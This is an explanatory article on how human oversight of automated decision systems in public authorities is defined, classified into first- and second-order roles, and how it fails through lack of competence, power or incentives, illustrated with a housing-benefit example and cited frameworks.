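# How human oversight of AI fails in public authorities

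## Human oversight of automated decisions in public authorities

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor the system and intervene in its outputs, or in how an organisation uses it, to reduce harm. Public authorities depend on it wherever software helps to decide who receives a benefit, which family a social worker visits or whether a defendant waits for trial at home. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, has defined the term twice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as at least one person actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, and discusses only real-time oversight, before an output takes effect. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes measures "during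 and after the operation" of a system, such as audits and appeals. The broader definition suits public authorities better because much of the checking of official decisions happens after they have been sent out. It covers both oversight that can change the initial decision (first-order oversight) and oversight that reviews and corrects it afterwards (second-order oversight).

### From fixed rules to agents

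An automated system in a public authority turns information about a person or situation into an output that an official acts on or that takes effect directly. The oldest kind applies fixed rules. Programmers write the conditions of a law or policy into code, so the same facts always produce the same result. For example, the program refuses a claim if the applicant's savings exceed the legal limit. Many routine tax and benefit calculations still work this way, and the EDPS counts them as automated decision-making although they involve no AI. Fixed rules can still do a lot of damage. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, standardised students' grades with a formula based on schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

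Risk scores usually come from machine learning, in which software builds a statistical model from patterns in past records, rather than from rules written by hand, and uses it to estimate what may happen in new cases. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) gives the example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model combines administrative records into scores that child-welfare staff use in screening. Prisons use similar tools. A UK parliamentary report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), records evidence that profiling prisoners disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

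Generative AI produces text, images or code on request, using large models that can do many tasks, whereas a risk model does one. Officials mostly use it for office work. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which covers the organisation's mostly rich member countries, found that 20 of 36 governments use it to support staff with tasks such as drafting and search. Australia's Department of Home Affairs has approved Microsoft 365 Copilot for its staff but does not allow such tools to make administrative decisions about individuals, according to *Department of Home Affairs*, a page on APS AI Tracker, a site that follows Australian agencies' AI statements. Office work and decision-making are harder to separate than that policy implies. Fifteen of the 36 governments in the OECD survey use generative AI for reports or summaries that inform decisions, and an official who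 reads only the summary of a file decides without seeing what the model left out.

Agents go a step further and act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes them as small, specialised pieces of software that make decisions and work, alone or together, towards objectives people have set in advance. *Agentic AI Hub* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes a German federal programme, launched in March 2026, that pairs 17 municipalities with ten start-ups. The programme's 18 pilot projects cover tasks such as housing benefit and naturalisation. In Ukraine, members of the public can use an agent directly. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile*, a resident types a request for a residency certificate into a chat and the assistant generates the document within minutes.

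Santoro argues that agents change the overseer's position. Earlier tools flagged a risk or ranked options, and an official could see where judgement was exercised. An agent carries out a continuing process and may set its own intermediate goals, so the important judgements lie in the objectives and trade-offs that designers fixed beforehand, and a reviewer at the end sees only their effects. His main illustration, a platform that runs a whole city, is hypothetical, and he accepts that public administration has not yet adopted such integrated systems. The German pilots are much smaller, but they concern decisions for which the law tends to call for human involvement.

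### How widely authorities use AI

The OECD found that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government. Between its 2023 and 2025 surveys, the share of countries using AI in internal processes rose from 70% to 86%, and the share using it in public services rose from 67% to 75%. Only 36% use it in policymaking. The survey answers describe 2023 and 2024 and leave out Germany and the United States, so they probably understate current use.

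US federal agencies have to report their uses of AI each year. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article puts growth since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, because they use different totals for 2024. Some of the growth reflects clearer instructions about what to report, and the inventory omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

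Agencies class 445 uses as "high-impact". This figure is more relevant to human oversight than the total, which counts a tool for sorting email the same as one that helps to process benefit claims. Agencies are supposed to publish details of testing, monitoring and appeals for these high-impact systems, but Brookings found some of the required information missing for more than 85% of those in service. As a result, outsiders often cannot tell from the inventory what oversight exists.

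AI use is also growing in other countries, and their records have similar gaps. In the New Zealand government's *2026 cross-agency AI survey* (2026), 59 organisations reported 545 uses, twice the previous total, with 31% in operation. The UK has no such total. Murray (2026), a minister, stated in *Government Departments*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, that no single mandatory mechanism counts every tool in use. Official inventories may also miss AI that staff use on their own initiative. ITIF (2026), a US technology think tank, reported a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries in which over 70% said they used AI and only 18% thought their government used it effectively. Google sponsored the survey, so the 70% figure warrants some caution.

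### Decision support, full automation and the loop

With decision support, a system supplies a score, a recommendation or a draft, and an official formally decides. A fully automated decision goes out without human judgement on the individual case. People still choose the data and set the threshold above which the program stops a payment as suspected fraud, but the program then applies that threshold to every claimant.

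Official vocabulary often does not distinguish decision support from automation. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) uses "automated decision-making" for digital technology that assists a decision, which covers both. This broad usage is partly justified, because decision support can become automation without any change to the software. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and a rehabilitation programme, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the score. The EDPS does not call every such tool an automated decision-maker, but it advises that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the authority should treat the system as if it ran on its own and design the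 oversight accordingly.

Authorities have a practical interest in where the line falls. Under the Biden administration, US agencies had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed the test to systems whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that most flagged systems had kept their status, but agencies had downgraded 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency can thus cite the official who decides as a reason for lighter safeguards, and whether that is fair depends on how much the official contributes to the decision.

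Engineers and lawyers distinguish between a person "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and a person "on the loop", who watches the system's overall operation and steps in when something looks wrong. A caseworker who approves or rejects every recommendation is in the loop, while a manager who follows weekly refusal rates and can suspend the program is on it. The caseworker needs time with the file and the authority to depart from the output. The manager needs statistics and what the EDPS calls "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. Some writers use these terms more loosely. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, applies the first phrase to any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making.

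### What is different about a public decision

Someone refused housing benefit cannot claim it from a competing state, whereas a customer rejected by one bank's credit model can try another bank. Many people subject to public decisions, such as taxpayers, prisoners and parents under investigation, also never chose to deal with the authority and cannot walk away from it. A private monopoly may have similar power over its customers, although it cannot detain them.

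In return, the law binds an authority more tightly. Officials may act only within their legal powers, and they commonly have to give reasons that the person affected can challenge. These rules are hard to apply to software. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) points out that public law in England and Wales developed to hold human officials to account. Basic questions remain open there, such as whether an authority may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. The Commission also considers that judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, is poorly suited to such systems. In some places, data-protection and AI laws add specific duties to involve a person.

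Decisions based on machine learning are particularly hard to give reasons for. An administrator can trace the logic of an ordinary database query step by step if the result looks odd, but Brookings observes that the reasoning behind a model's recommendation to refuse a benefit may be harder to explain or reproduce. The official still has to sign a letter explaining the refusal, and "the score was high" gives the claimant nothing to dispute.

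### Front-line officials and their discretion

Many of the most disputed systems are used where the state deals directly with individuals. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, places them in courts, police departments, schools and welfare agencies, whose staff apply general policy to particular people. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called these staff "street-level bureaucrats" and described their position as an "essential paradox". They must follow set rules so that everyone is treated alike, but also use discretion to respond to individual circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other.

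Suppose claimants lose a benefit if they miss two appointments. Without exceptions, this rule is predictable and treats everyone equally, but it also penalises a claimant who was in hospital. If the rule excuses absence "for good reason", an official can take the hospital stay into account, but another official may refuse the same excuse. Discretion lets officials respond to cases that the drafters never imagined, but it also lets them act on prejudice or whim. Green notes that there is no objective answer to how much discretion officials should have.

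Algorithms appeal to governments partly because they could make decisions more consistent. Green cites research in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants did. He also cites tools in criminal justice, education and welfare that had high error rates and were biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes. These findings can both be true, because a careful research model may beat officials on historical records while the product an agency buys and uses performs badly.

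Even if its predictions were excellent, software that follows predetermined rules could not adapt to a case its designers did not foresee. This matters because, on a view that Green reports, public agencies' legitimacy (their entitlement to decide) depends partly on their expertise and flexibility. Green was writing in 2022, before generative AI spread through government offices. A language model can take into account a claimant's letter about the hospital, so the objection about rigidity applies less to it. Using one still leaves open who exercised the discretion and who is accountable for it.

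Human oversight appears to let a legislature combine the consistency of an algorithm with an official's judgement about the individual, rather than choose between them. This works only if the official knows when to follow the algorithm's output and when to disregard it.

### Three reasons for human oversight

Governments and lawmakers justify human oversight by saying that it reduces errors, protects values such as dignity and accountability, and gives the public grounds for trust, but they seldom test these claims. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals and found that policymakers invoked rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that oversight advances them.

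Measuring whether oversight reduces errors requires comparing the official and the system working together against each working alone, on cases where the right answer is known. In child protection that is often impossible, since after a child has gone into care nobody can observe what would have happened at home. The EDPS suggests that organisations track error detection rates and how often overseers override the system. The override rate is of little use by itself, because an official who overrides one output in ten may be catching mistakes or making them. The EDPS also suggests planting known anomalies among the cases and recording how accurately operators respond, which is more useful because the right answer is available. It adds that a system which needs frequent human correction is not ready for use.

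The argument from values can only partly be tested by measurement. If it is wrong to take away someone's liberty on the basis of a calculation alone, it is wrong even when the calculation is more accurate than a judge. But one can check whether a given office meets the argument's requirements by finding out whether the official read the file, how many minutes each case received, whether the official could really depart from the score, and whether a named person answers for the outcome. A badly designed role can even weaken accountability, and the EDPS warns against adding a human to deflect responsibility for what the system does.

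Testing whether human oversight increases public trust requires surveys and experiments on public attitudes. Some research suggests that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. Hearing this would have the same effect even if the human approved every decision, and a claimant who trusts such a process may not appeal a wrong decision that they would otherwise have challenged. Evidence that people feel reassured therefore supports oversight only where separate evidence shows that the overseers do their work.

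## First-order and second-order oversight

A caseworker who reads a claim before the authority's decision can prevent a wrong refusal, while an appeal judge can only correct one afterwards. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, classifies overseers by this difference. First-order overseers have counterfactual influence, meaning that their involvement could have changed the initial output. Second-order overseers can only correct or reverse a decision once the initial output exists. Laux mostly uses the terms "first-degree" and "second-degree" oversight, but writes "first- and second-order" once.

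The test is whether the overseer could have changed a decision. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation for a year still has counterfactual influence if he could have rejected one and his rejection would have stood. If the software does not let him depart from the score, he has no such influence, whatever his job description says. Laux sets aside how well people perform the role, so a first-order overseer may still miss every error.

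Laux calls first-order oversight constitutive because, in decision support, the official's judgement is part of making the decision. He calls second-order oversight corrective. It applies to both decision support and full automation, because a claimant may appeal against a refusal whether an official or a program made it.

### One benefit decision

Suppose a woman claims housing benefit. A program compares her declared income with tax records, gives the claim a risk score of 82 out of 100 and recommends refusal. It has added together the salaries from two jobs, although she left one before starting the other. A caseworker opens the file, which includes her payslips. If he notices the dates on them, he approves the claim; otherwise, the agency sends a refusal letter. Either way, he is a first-order overseer, because the outcome depends on his judgement.

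Once the refusal has taken effect, only second-order overseers can help her. She objects, and a reviewing officer at the agency looks at the file again. If the officer upholds the refusal, she can appeal to a tribunal, which may overturn it and order the agency to pay the arrears. Meanwhile, an auditor samples the year's refusals and finds that the program often double-counts the income of people who have changed jobs. None of them can undo the delay in paying her, and by the time the tribunal rules, she may have borrowed money for rent or lost her flat.

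Second-order oversight can have several layers, in which one body checks another. Laux's example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Software removes many posts that break the company's rules and sends a smaller number to human moderators. These moderators are first-order overseers as long as their judgement decides whether a post stays up. The Oversight Board, a separate body, hears appeals against the results. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. The reviewing officer, the tribunal and any higher court form similar layers above the benefit caseworker.

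### Gates and switches

Laux has since revised his classification with the philosopher and computer scientist Kevin Baum. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux 2026) separates the question of whether a decision can happen without the person from the question of when the person can act. The 2023 definition combined the two.

Baum and Laux reserve the phrase "in the loop" for a person without whose contribution the process cannot produce a decision, and they compare this person to a gate. A person "on the loop" is more like a switch. The process produces decisions without her, but she can prevent, change or override them. A well-known scale of automation puts a computer that acts if a human approves one step below a computer that acts unless a human vetoes it in time. Baum and Laux argue that these differ in kind, because only the first requires a human contribution.

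When the caseworker is off sick, refusals that need his approval wait for him, but refusals that go out at midnight unless he stops them all go out unchecked. He has counterfactual influence under both arrangements, so he is a first-order overseer in both, but his inattention does more damage under the second, where he is a switch.

Baum and Laux also divide corrective roles by timing. Synchronous oversight can stop or change a decision before it takes effect. Asynchronous oversight is periodic review, such as a weekly audit, that changes how the system handles later cases. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits on the system in advance and revises them based on its results. An appeal against a refusal fits none of these categories well, because the tribunal acts after the refusal has taken effect but changes that refusal rather than the system's later behaviour. The gap is understandable,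 since Baum and Laux are mainly concerned with systems in operation, but appeals are too important in public administration to leave out. Laux's older category of second-order oversight explicitly includes them.

The revision also narrows the word "overseer". Baum and Laux reserve it for someone in a corrective role who is prepared and able to monitor the process and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A caseworker who must approve every refusal is part of the process, and he counts as an overseer only if he also monitors it from outside the chain of decisions. They have a good reason for this restriction, since someone who clicks "approve" all day may not be checking anything. But many human oversight policies are about such officials, and excluding them by definition would make the policies harder to assess. The 2023 definition is more practical here because it includes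 the caseworker and leaves open whether he oversees well. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that someone who runs a process may lose the distance needed to criticise it.

### Hard cases

Suppose the housing-benefit program stopped suspicious payments automatically, and an official had set the threshold at a score of 80. The woman's payment, which scored 82, would stop, but it would go through if the threshold were 85. The official passes the counterfactual test because she determined the outcome, even though she never saw the claim. Laux discusses the same problem with developers who set the threshold for rejecting card payments, and he would decide case by case whether to count developers as overseers. He favours giving them some oversight duties where a system keeps changing after release and its users could not oversee it effectively on their own.

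Counterfactual influence alone is too broad a test to settle this case. The legislators who fixed the income limit and the clerk who entered the tax record also influenced the outcome, but nobody would call them overseers. Oversight also requires monitoring. Baum and Laux count setting rules in advance as a corrective role only if the rules govern a live process in a particular setting and whoever sets them can inspect the results and revise the rules. An official who checks each month how many stopped payments were legitimate and adjusts the threshold accordingly meets this condition, but a contractor who set the threshold at 80 before the launch and then left for another project was only designing the system.

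A team leader who checks letters before they go out is a first-order overseer, even though the caseworker has already made up his mind, because the draft does not yet affect the claimant. Baum and Laux also treat review as first-order when an organisation holds back a batch of decisions until someone has reviewed it. The length of the delay does not matter if the reviewer can still act before the decision takes effect. If the team leader reads the same letters with the same care the day after the refusals take effect, she is a second-order overseer.

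Many caseworkers see only the cases that a program routes to them. If the program receives 10,000 claims, decides 9,400 by itself and sends 600 to a caseworker, he has counterfactual influence over those 600 and none over the rest, which are fully automated decisions. Meta's moderators are in the same position. An agency can truthfully say that people review its difficult cases, but the program determines which cases count as difficult. If it wrongly refuses a claim that it treats as routine, no official will look at the refusal unless the claimant complains or an auditor picks it.

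An objection heard inside the same agency is second-order oversight if the refusal has taken effect, even though it may seem more like a second attempt at the decision than a correction of it. Laux's definition does not require independence, so the reviewer can be a close colleague of the original decision-maker. The case is harder to classify if the agency keeps paying an existing claimant until her time for objecting has run out. On Laux's wording, the refusal letter is the initial output and the reviewing officer corrects it. On Baum and Laux's approach, the refusal has not yet taken effect, so the officer can still prevent it. Their approach fits the claimant's situation better because she has not lost any money, although she still had to ask for the review.

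Some judges hear the evidence and decide the case afresh, rather than only checking whether the agency acted lawfully. Such a judge fully determines the new decision, but she is a second-order overseer of the agency's refusal because it took effect months earlier. The same judge could also be a first-order overseer of how the court uses a reoffending score, if she consults the score before sentencing, because no sentence exists until she decides.

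The auditor in the housing-benefit example is a second-order overseer of the refusals in her sample. She is not a first-order overseer of later claims, because she will not consider any of them. Calling her one would wrongly suggest that someone could have caught an error in each claim. If the agency corrects the program because of her report, thousands of later decisions will be different. This looks like counterfactual influence, but Baum and Laux's category of asynchronous oversight describes it better, because she changes the process rather than an individual decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, applies the same category to a system that people review periodically.

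The distinction is therefore clear once the decision and the moment it takes effect are specified. It is less clear when people influence a whole class of decisions, as the threshold-setter and the auditor do, and when the moment of effect is disputed. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their own classification depends on where the boundaries of the decision process are drawn. In their example, a driver has a different role in each of a car's decision processes. The car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene.

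A public authority could exploit this flexibility by describing the claim, the refusal and the objection as one process. It could then say that a human takes part in its decisions even when a program issues every refusal. A better boundary is the first point at which the person affected loses money, liberty or a legal right. The first order then includes anyone who was monitoring the system and whose judgement could have prevented that loss, and the second includes anyone who can only undo it.

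### Comparison with Green and Gaube

Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision. His example is a judge who decides whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. This corresponds to first-order oversight. He contrasts it with "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify an algorithm and obtain public approval before using it.

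Institutional oversight differs from second-order oversight because it comes before there is any decision to correct, though both can involve bodies above the front-line official. In the housing-benefit example, it would address whether the agency should use the matching program at all. As Green uses the terms, his conclusion that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies assign to them applies only to people such as the caseworker. Tribunals and auditors may fail too, but showing this requires separate evidence.

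*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that distinguishes a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work itself, the AI system, any people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor that work and intervene in it, with their own tools and organisation. Overseers at every level follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding whether to act and intervening if necessary.

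Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer often needs at least three kinds of overseer. Real-time overseers halt, change or override individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers review performance across many cases and can retrain the system or reorganise the work. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations.

They illustrate this with a program that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager receives warnings about sound quality and transcription, and can ignore a score and make his own assessment. A technician compares scores across groups and can stop the scoring. Compliance officers judge whether problems others report amount to unfairness,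 and can also stop the scoring or suggest how to fix it. The layers consist of roles, so one person can belong to several. The hiring manager, for example, both performs the task and oversees it.

The following table applies these classifications to the housing-benefit example.

| Person | Order, for the claimant's refusal | Baum and Laux | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker who has to approve each refusal | First | Gate | Task layer and real-time oversight |
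| Team leader who can pull a letter before it goes out | First | Switch, synchronous | Real-time oversight |
| Official who monitors results and revises the threshold | First, but without seeing the case | Switch, anticipatory | Systemic oversight |
| Reviewing officer or tribunal, after the refusal takes effect | Second | No clear place | No clear place |
| Auditor | Second | Switch, asynchronous | Systemic or compliance oversight |

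Appeals are again the weak point. A rejected applicant's complaint might lead a compliance officer to demand changes to the interview program, but none of the three layers is specifically responsible for reconsidering her application. A private employer may be free to offer no such review, but a public authority often is not, because the law commonly gives people a right to challenge decisions about them. The framework is more useful than Laux's two orders for allocating work within an organisation, but his distinction better shows what an individual can still obtain after a wrong decision.

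### Liability, timing and remedies

Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, asks who should compensate someone who suffers discrimination from an AI tool supervised by a human-resources professional: the developer, the organisation that bought the tool or the professional. Laux suggests that the answer may depend on whether the human's intervention is part of making the decision (constitutive) or a correction of it (corrective). The benefit caseworker helped to cause the refusal, so the claimant can argue that he should have read the payslips. A tribunal that wrongly dismisses her appeal prolongs a loss that began with the refusal.

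A first-order overseer can also make it harder for the injured person to prove a claim. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof for people harmed by AI systems, except where a human decision came between the system's output and the damage. The Commission reasoned that proof would then be no harder than in a case without AI. That is doubtful, because the claimant might have to show that the official should have distrusted the software, which would require knowing how it worked. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, but the same difficulty can arise under ordinary liability rules.

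First-order overseers are also convenient to blame. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the investigation could have been more thorough, but he holds the police leadership and the suppliers more responsible because they had introduced a poorly tested technology known to have low accuracy on Black faces. Inquiries that look only for the last person who could have changed the outcome tend to miss those earlier choices.

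Timing affects who benefits from oversight as well as how much harm it prevents. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden on the legal forms human involvement can take. Checks may cover every output or only a sample, and they may always take place or start only when the affected person asks. A caseworker who must approve each refusal checks the claims of people who would never appeal, including those who do not realise the agency has made a mistake. A tribunal helps only people who appeal, but it may have more time and can hear from the claimant directly.

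A later correction can make up for the harm of some decisions better than others. Arrears with interest may come close to repairing a short delay in a benefit payment, but nothing can give back a month in custody or a month in which a child was wrongly separated from her parents. The case for an effective first-order check is therefore much stronger for decisions about custody or separating families. Baum and Laux think people may be unable to react in time to AI agents that take many steps at high speed, and that limits set in advance may work better.

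European law treats some of these forms of involvement differently from others. In 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still in draft, Laux left open whether its human oversight article would cover second-order oversight. Lauber-Rönsberg reads the Act as covering only oversight that takes place while the system is in use, by someone who can intervene in its operation, for example by stopping it or overriding its output. For fully automated decisions, Laux locates second-order oversight in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which provides rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

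The remedies differ too. Before the refusal takes effect, the caseworker can approve the claim or ask for another payslip. Afterwards, the tribunal can award the woman her arrears, but the program will continue to double-count other people's salaries unless someone passes the ruling on to the staff who maintain it. The auditor's report can lead the agency to correct the program for future claimants, but the woman will gain nothing unless the agency also reopens old refusals. To correct both the individual decision and its cause, an agency therefore has to send tribunal rulings to its technical staff and use audit findings to identify past claimants it owes money.

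## The main categories of oversight failure

A caseworker who lets a wrong refusal of housing benefit go out may have overlooked the dates on the claimant's payslips. He may also have noticed the error but been unable to correct it in the software, or decided that correcting it was not worth an argument with his manager. The claimant loses the same money in all three cases, but the agency would need a different remedy for each. Researchers and regulators have sorted such failures in several ways, and they disagree even about where tiredness and lack of time belong.

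### Skill and motive

Laux distinguishes two challenges, lack of competence and wrong incentives. Lack of competence includes poor training, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking) and algorithm aversion (the tendency to prefer a human prediction even when the algorithm is more accurate). Overseers have the wrong incentives when they have some reason to do the job badly. Laux combines each challenge with each of the two orders of oversight and labels the four resulting areas of concern A to D. His table contains only the letters; the examples below come from his discussion.

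| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | A: a doctor who knows medicine but not how to work with the AI system | B: an auditor without the statistics to detect biased recommendations |
| Wrong incentives | C: a reviewer who is bored or short of time | D: an auditor who hopes the developer will hire them again |

Separating the orders is useful because overseers of the same system may need different skills. The hospital's auditor may need advanced statistics but probably not a full medical education. Laux also expects automation bias to differ between the orders. In experiments he cites, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, but the effect was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. He infers that an untrained reviewer choosing between a program's prediction and a colleague's may favour the program more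 than the colleague did. This is a prediction, and nobody in those experiments was reviewing an official decision.

Laux's treatment of time is less convincing. He places it under incentives, but a reviewer with 30 seconds per file may already want to read it properly, and a bonus would not make her read faster. His table also has no row for overseers who lack the power to change a result, perhaps because his definition of first-order oversight excludes them. That is consistent, but it leaves out officials whose job is to correct errors and whose software prevents it. It is more useful to count everyone with an oversight task as an overseer and to treat a lack of influence as a failure.

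### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that it is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning that some action available to her would avert the harm. She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and choose the right action. She needs self-control to decide on that action and follow it through. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. How much knowledge or power is enough depends on the setting.

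An overseer does not gain causal power from what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a caseworker who can override a score but dreads the paperwork does have causal power. If he fails to use it, the cause is his intentions.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions because it contributes to several of them at once, since a competent person both knows what to do and is able to do it. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. On this account, it is unfair to blame a caseworker for an error he had no means of correcting, but fair to blame one who could have corrected it and did not care. They warn that this is not a definition of legal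 responsibility.

The conditions are harder to separate in a real office. The researchers say that exhaustion undermines epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, so knowing that a reviewer was exhausted does not show which condition failed. Their definition describes an individual, so it would need adapting for a tribunal panel or an audit office. It fits both orders of oversight, because the researchers count reversing a faulty decision as oversight.

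A later framework by Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux and two members of Sterz's team, lists authority, skills and willingness separately among the things an overseer needs to intervene, and adds coordination. In their example of an AI hiring system, the researchers found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers. Each might leave a check to the other, so an error could get through even if both were skilled, authorised and well-meaning.

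### Where failures begin

Oversight failures can also be classified by which part of the arrangement went wrong, rather than by what the overseer lacked. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses five categories: failures of the machine, of the process and workflow, of the interface between human and machine, and of the human, as well as outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws or political pressure. The classification is based partly on ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, whose developers understood technical faults well but tended to dismiss everything else as "human error", and therefore as somebody else's problem. The last four categories separate the failures that these developers grouped together.

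Chiodo and colleagues apply their categories of failure to a 2018 death in Arizona, when a self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified them, and it warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. They find failures of the machine, the workflow, the interface and the human, and they count the law's later failure to hold Uber accountable as the outside circumstance. The legal failure came too late to have caused the death, but the other four show that a single accident can involve several categories.

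Chiodo and colleagues also link failures to the design of the overseer's role. Someone who can only stop a process is especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and lack of courage, while someone who makes a single judgement at the end depends heavily on how clearly the system presents its output.

Sorting failures by location can split one problem across several categories. In this scheme, "fatigue" is a human failure, while "lack of rest" is a workflow failure. Reasons for not intervening fall under workflow (conflicts of interest), human failures (lack of courage) and outside circumstances (political pressure). Machine faults are not in themselves oversight failures, since catching them is the overseer's job.

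The EDPS lists 12 false assumptions that organisations make about oversight. Two concern the technology, such as the assumption that a system will hand over to a human when it meets an unusual case. Seven concern how people and systems interact, and three concern people, including the assumption that operators know what to do. A manager could usefully check each one before launching a system. But the list covers only real-time oversight, so it leaves out failed appeals and audits, and some of its headings combine very different problems. The assumption that operators have the authority to decide, for example, covers people who fear the consequences of an override, people who feel unqualified to challenge the system, and an external advisory group that could not change how Ofqual applied its exam-grading formula. Reassurance might help people who are afraid, and training might help those who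 feel unqualified, but neither would have let the advisory group change a grade.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) for organisations that design human checks, groups the relevant factors under four headings: human; technology and design; process; and governance. The final guidelines keep these factors but list technology and design separately, according to NL Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The AP discusses automation bias under technology and design, while Chiodo and colleagues assign it to the human, the EDPS to the interaction between people and systems, and Laux to competence. Each choice is defensible, because the deference happens in someone's mind but the order in which a screen presents information can encourage it. The choice matters because an authority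 that regards automation bias as a human weakness will probably train its staff without changing the screen.

### Competence, power and incentives

To correct an error, an overseer has to recognise it, be able to change the result, and choose to do so. Oversight failures therefore fall into three categories. Overseers who lack competence cannot tell when the system is wrong. Those who lack power do not have the authority, time or technical means to change the result. Those with the wrong incentives could correct the error but have reasons not to.

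All three failures can occur at both orders of oversight. A tribunal may not understand how a risk score works, may lack the power to order changes to the program, or may prefer not to embarrass the agency that funds it. An auditor may have the necessary skills and independence but no access to the records. Adding power to Laux's table therefore increases his areas of concern from four to six. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) supports the addition.

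That paper describes "fictional human oversight", in which reviewers are formally in the loop but lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to oversee the AI. A lack of expertise or evidence is a problem of competence, while a lack of time or authority is a problem of power.

| Classification | Lack of competence | Lack of power | Wrong incentives | No clear place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
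| Laux | Areas A and B | No row; lack of time appears under incentives | Areas C and D | |
| Sterz and colleagues | Epistemic access | Causal power | Fitting intentions | Self-control |
| Chiodo and colleagues | Poor training, incomprehensible outputs, automation bias | Insufficient power, insufficient reaction time | Conflict of interest, lack of courage, political pressure | Machine faults |
| EDPS | Assumptions that operators know what to do and that automation does not sway them | Assumptions that operators have the authority and the tools to override | Assumption that operators have fitting intentions | Assumptions about the technology |
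| AP | Competence, automation bias, training | Authority, workload | No heading of its own | |
| Gaube and colleagues | Skills, situation awareness | Authority, feasibility of intervening | Willingness | Coordination |

Self-control is the hardest item to classify. An official who has watched a reliable system for six hours may stop noticing errors that she would have spotted in the morning. She cannot tell that the system is wrong, so this counts as lack of competence, although the label sounds unfair to a tired expert. A fourth category for attention would avoid that label, but it would separate two failures that look identical in the file, where both appear as an error that nobody noticed. Coordination failures belong under competence if one overseer never receives what the other knows, and under incentives if each is content to leave the work to the other.

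### Tired, rushed or afraid

A tired reviewer may miss the dates on the payslips, which is a failure of competence, or she may see them and approve the refusal anyway because she wants to go home, which is a failure of incentives. Laux puts tiredness under incentives, which fits only the second case. In either case, the agency may have caused the problem by giving her too many files, so it helps to record the location of a failure, as Chiodo and colleagues do, as well as its category.

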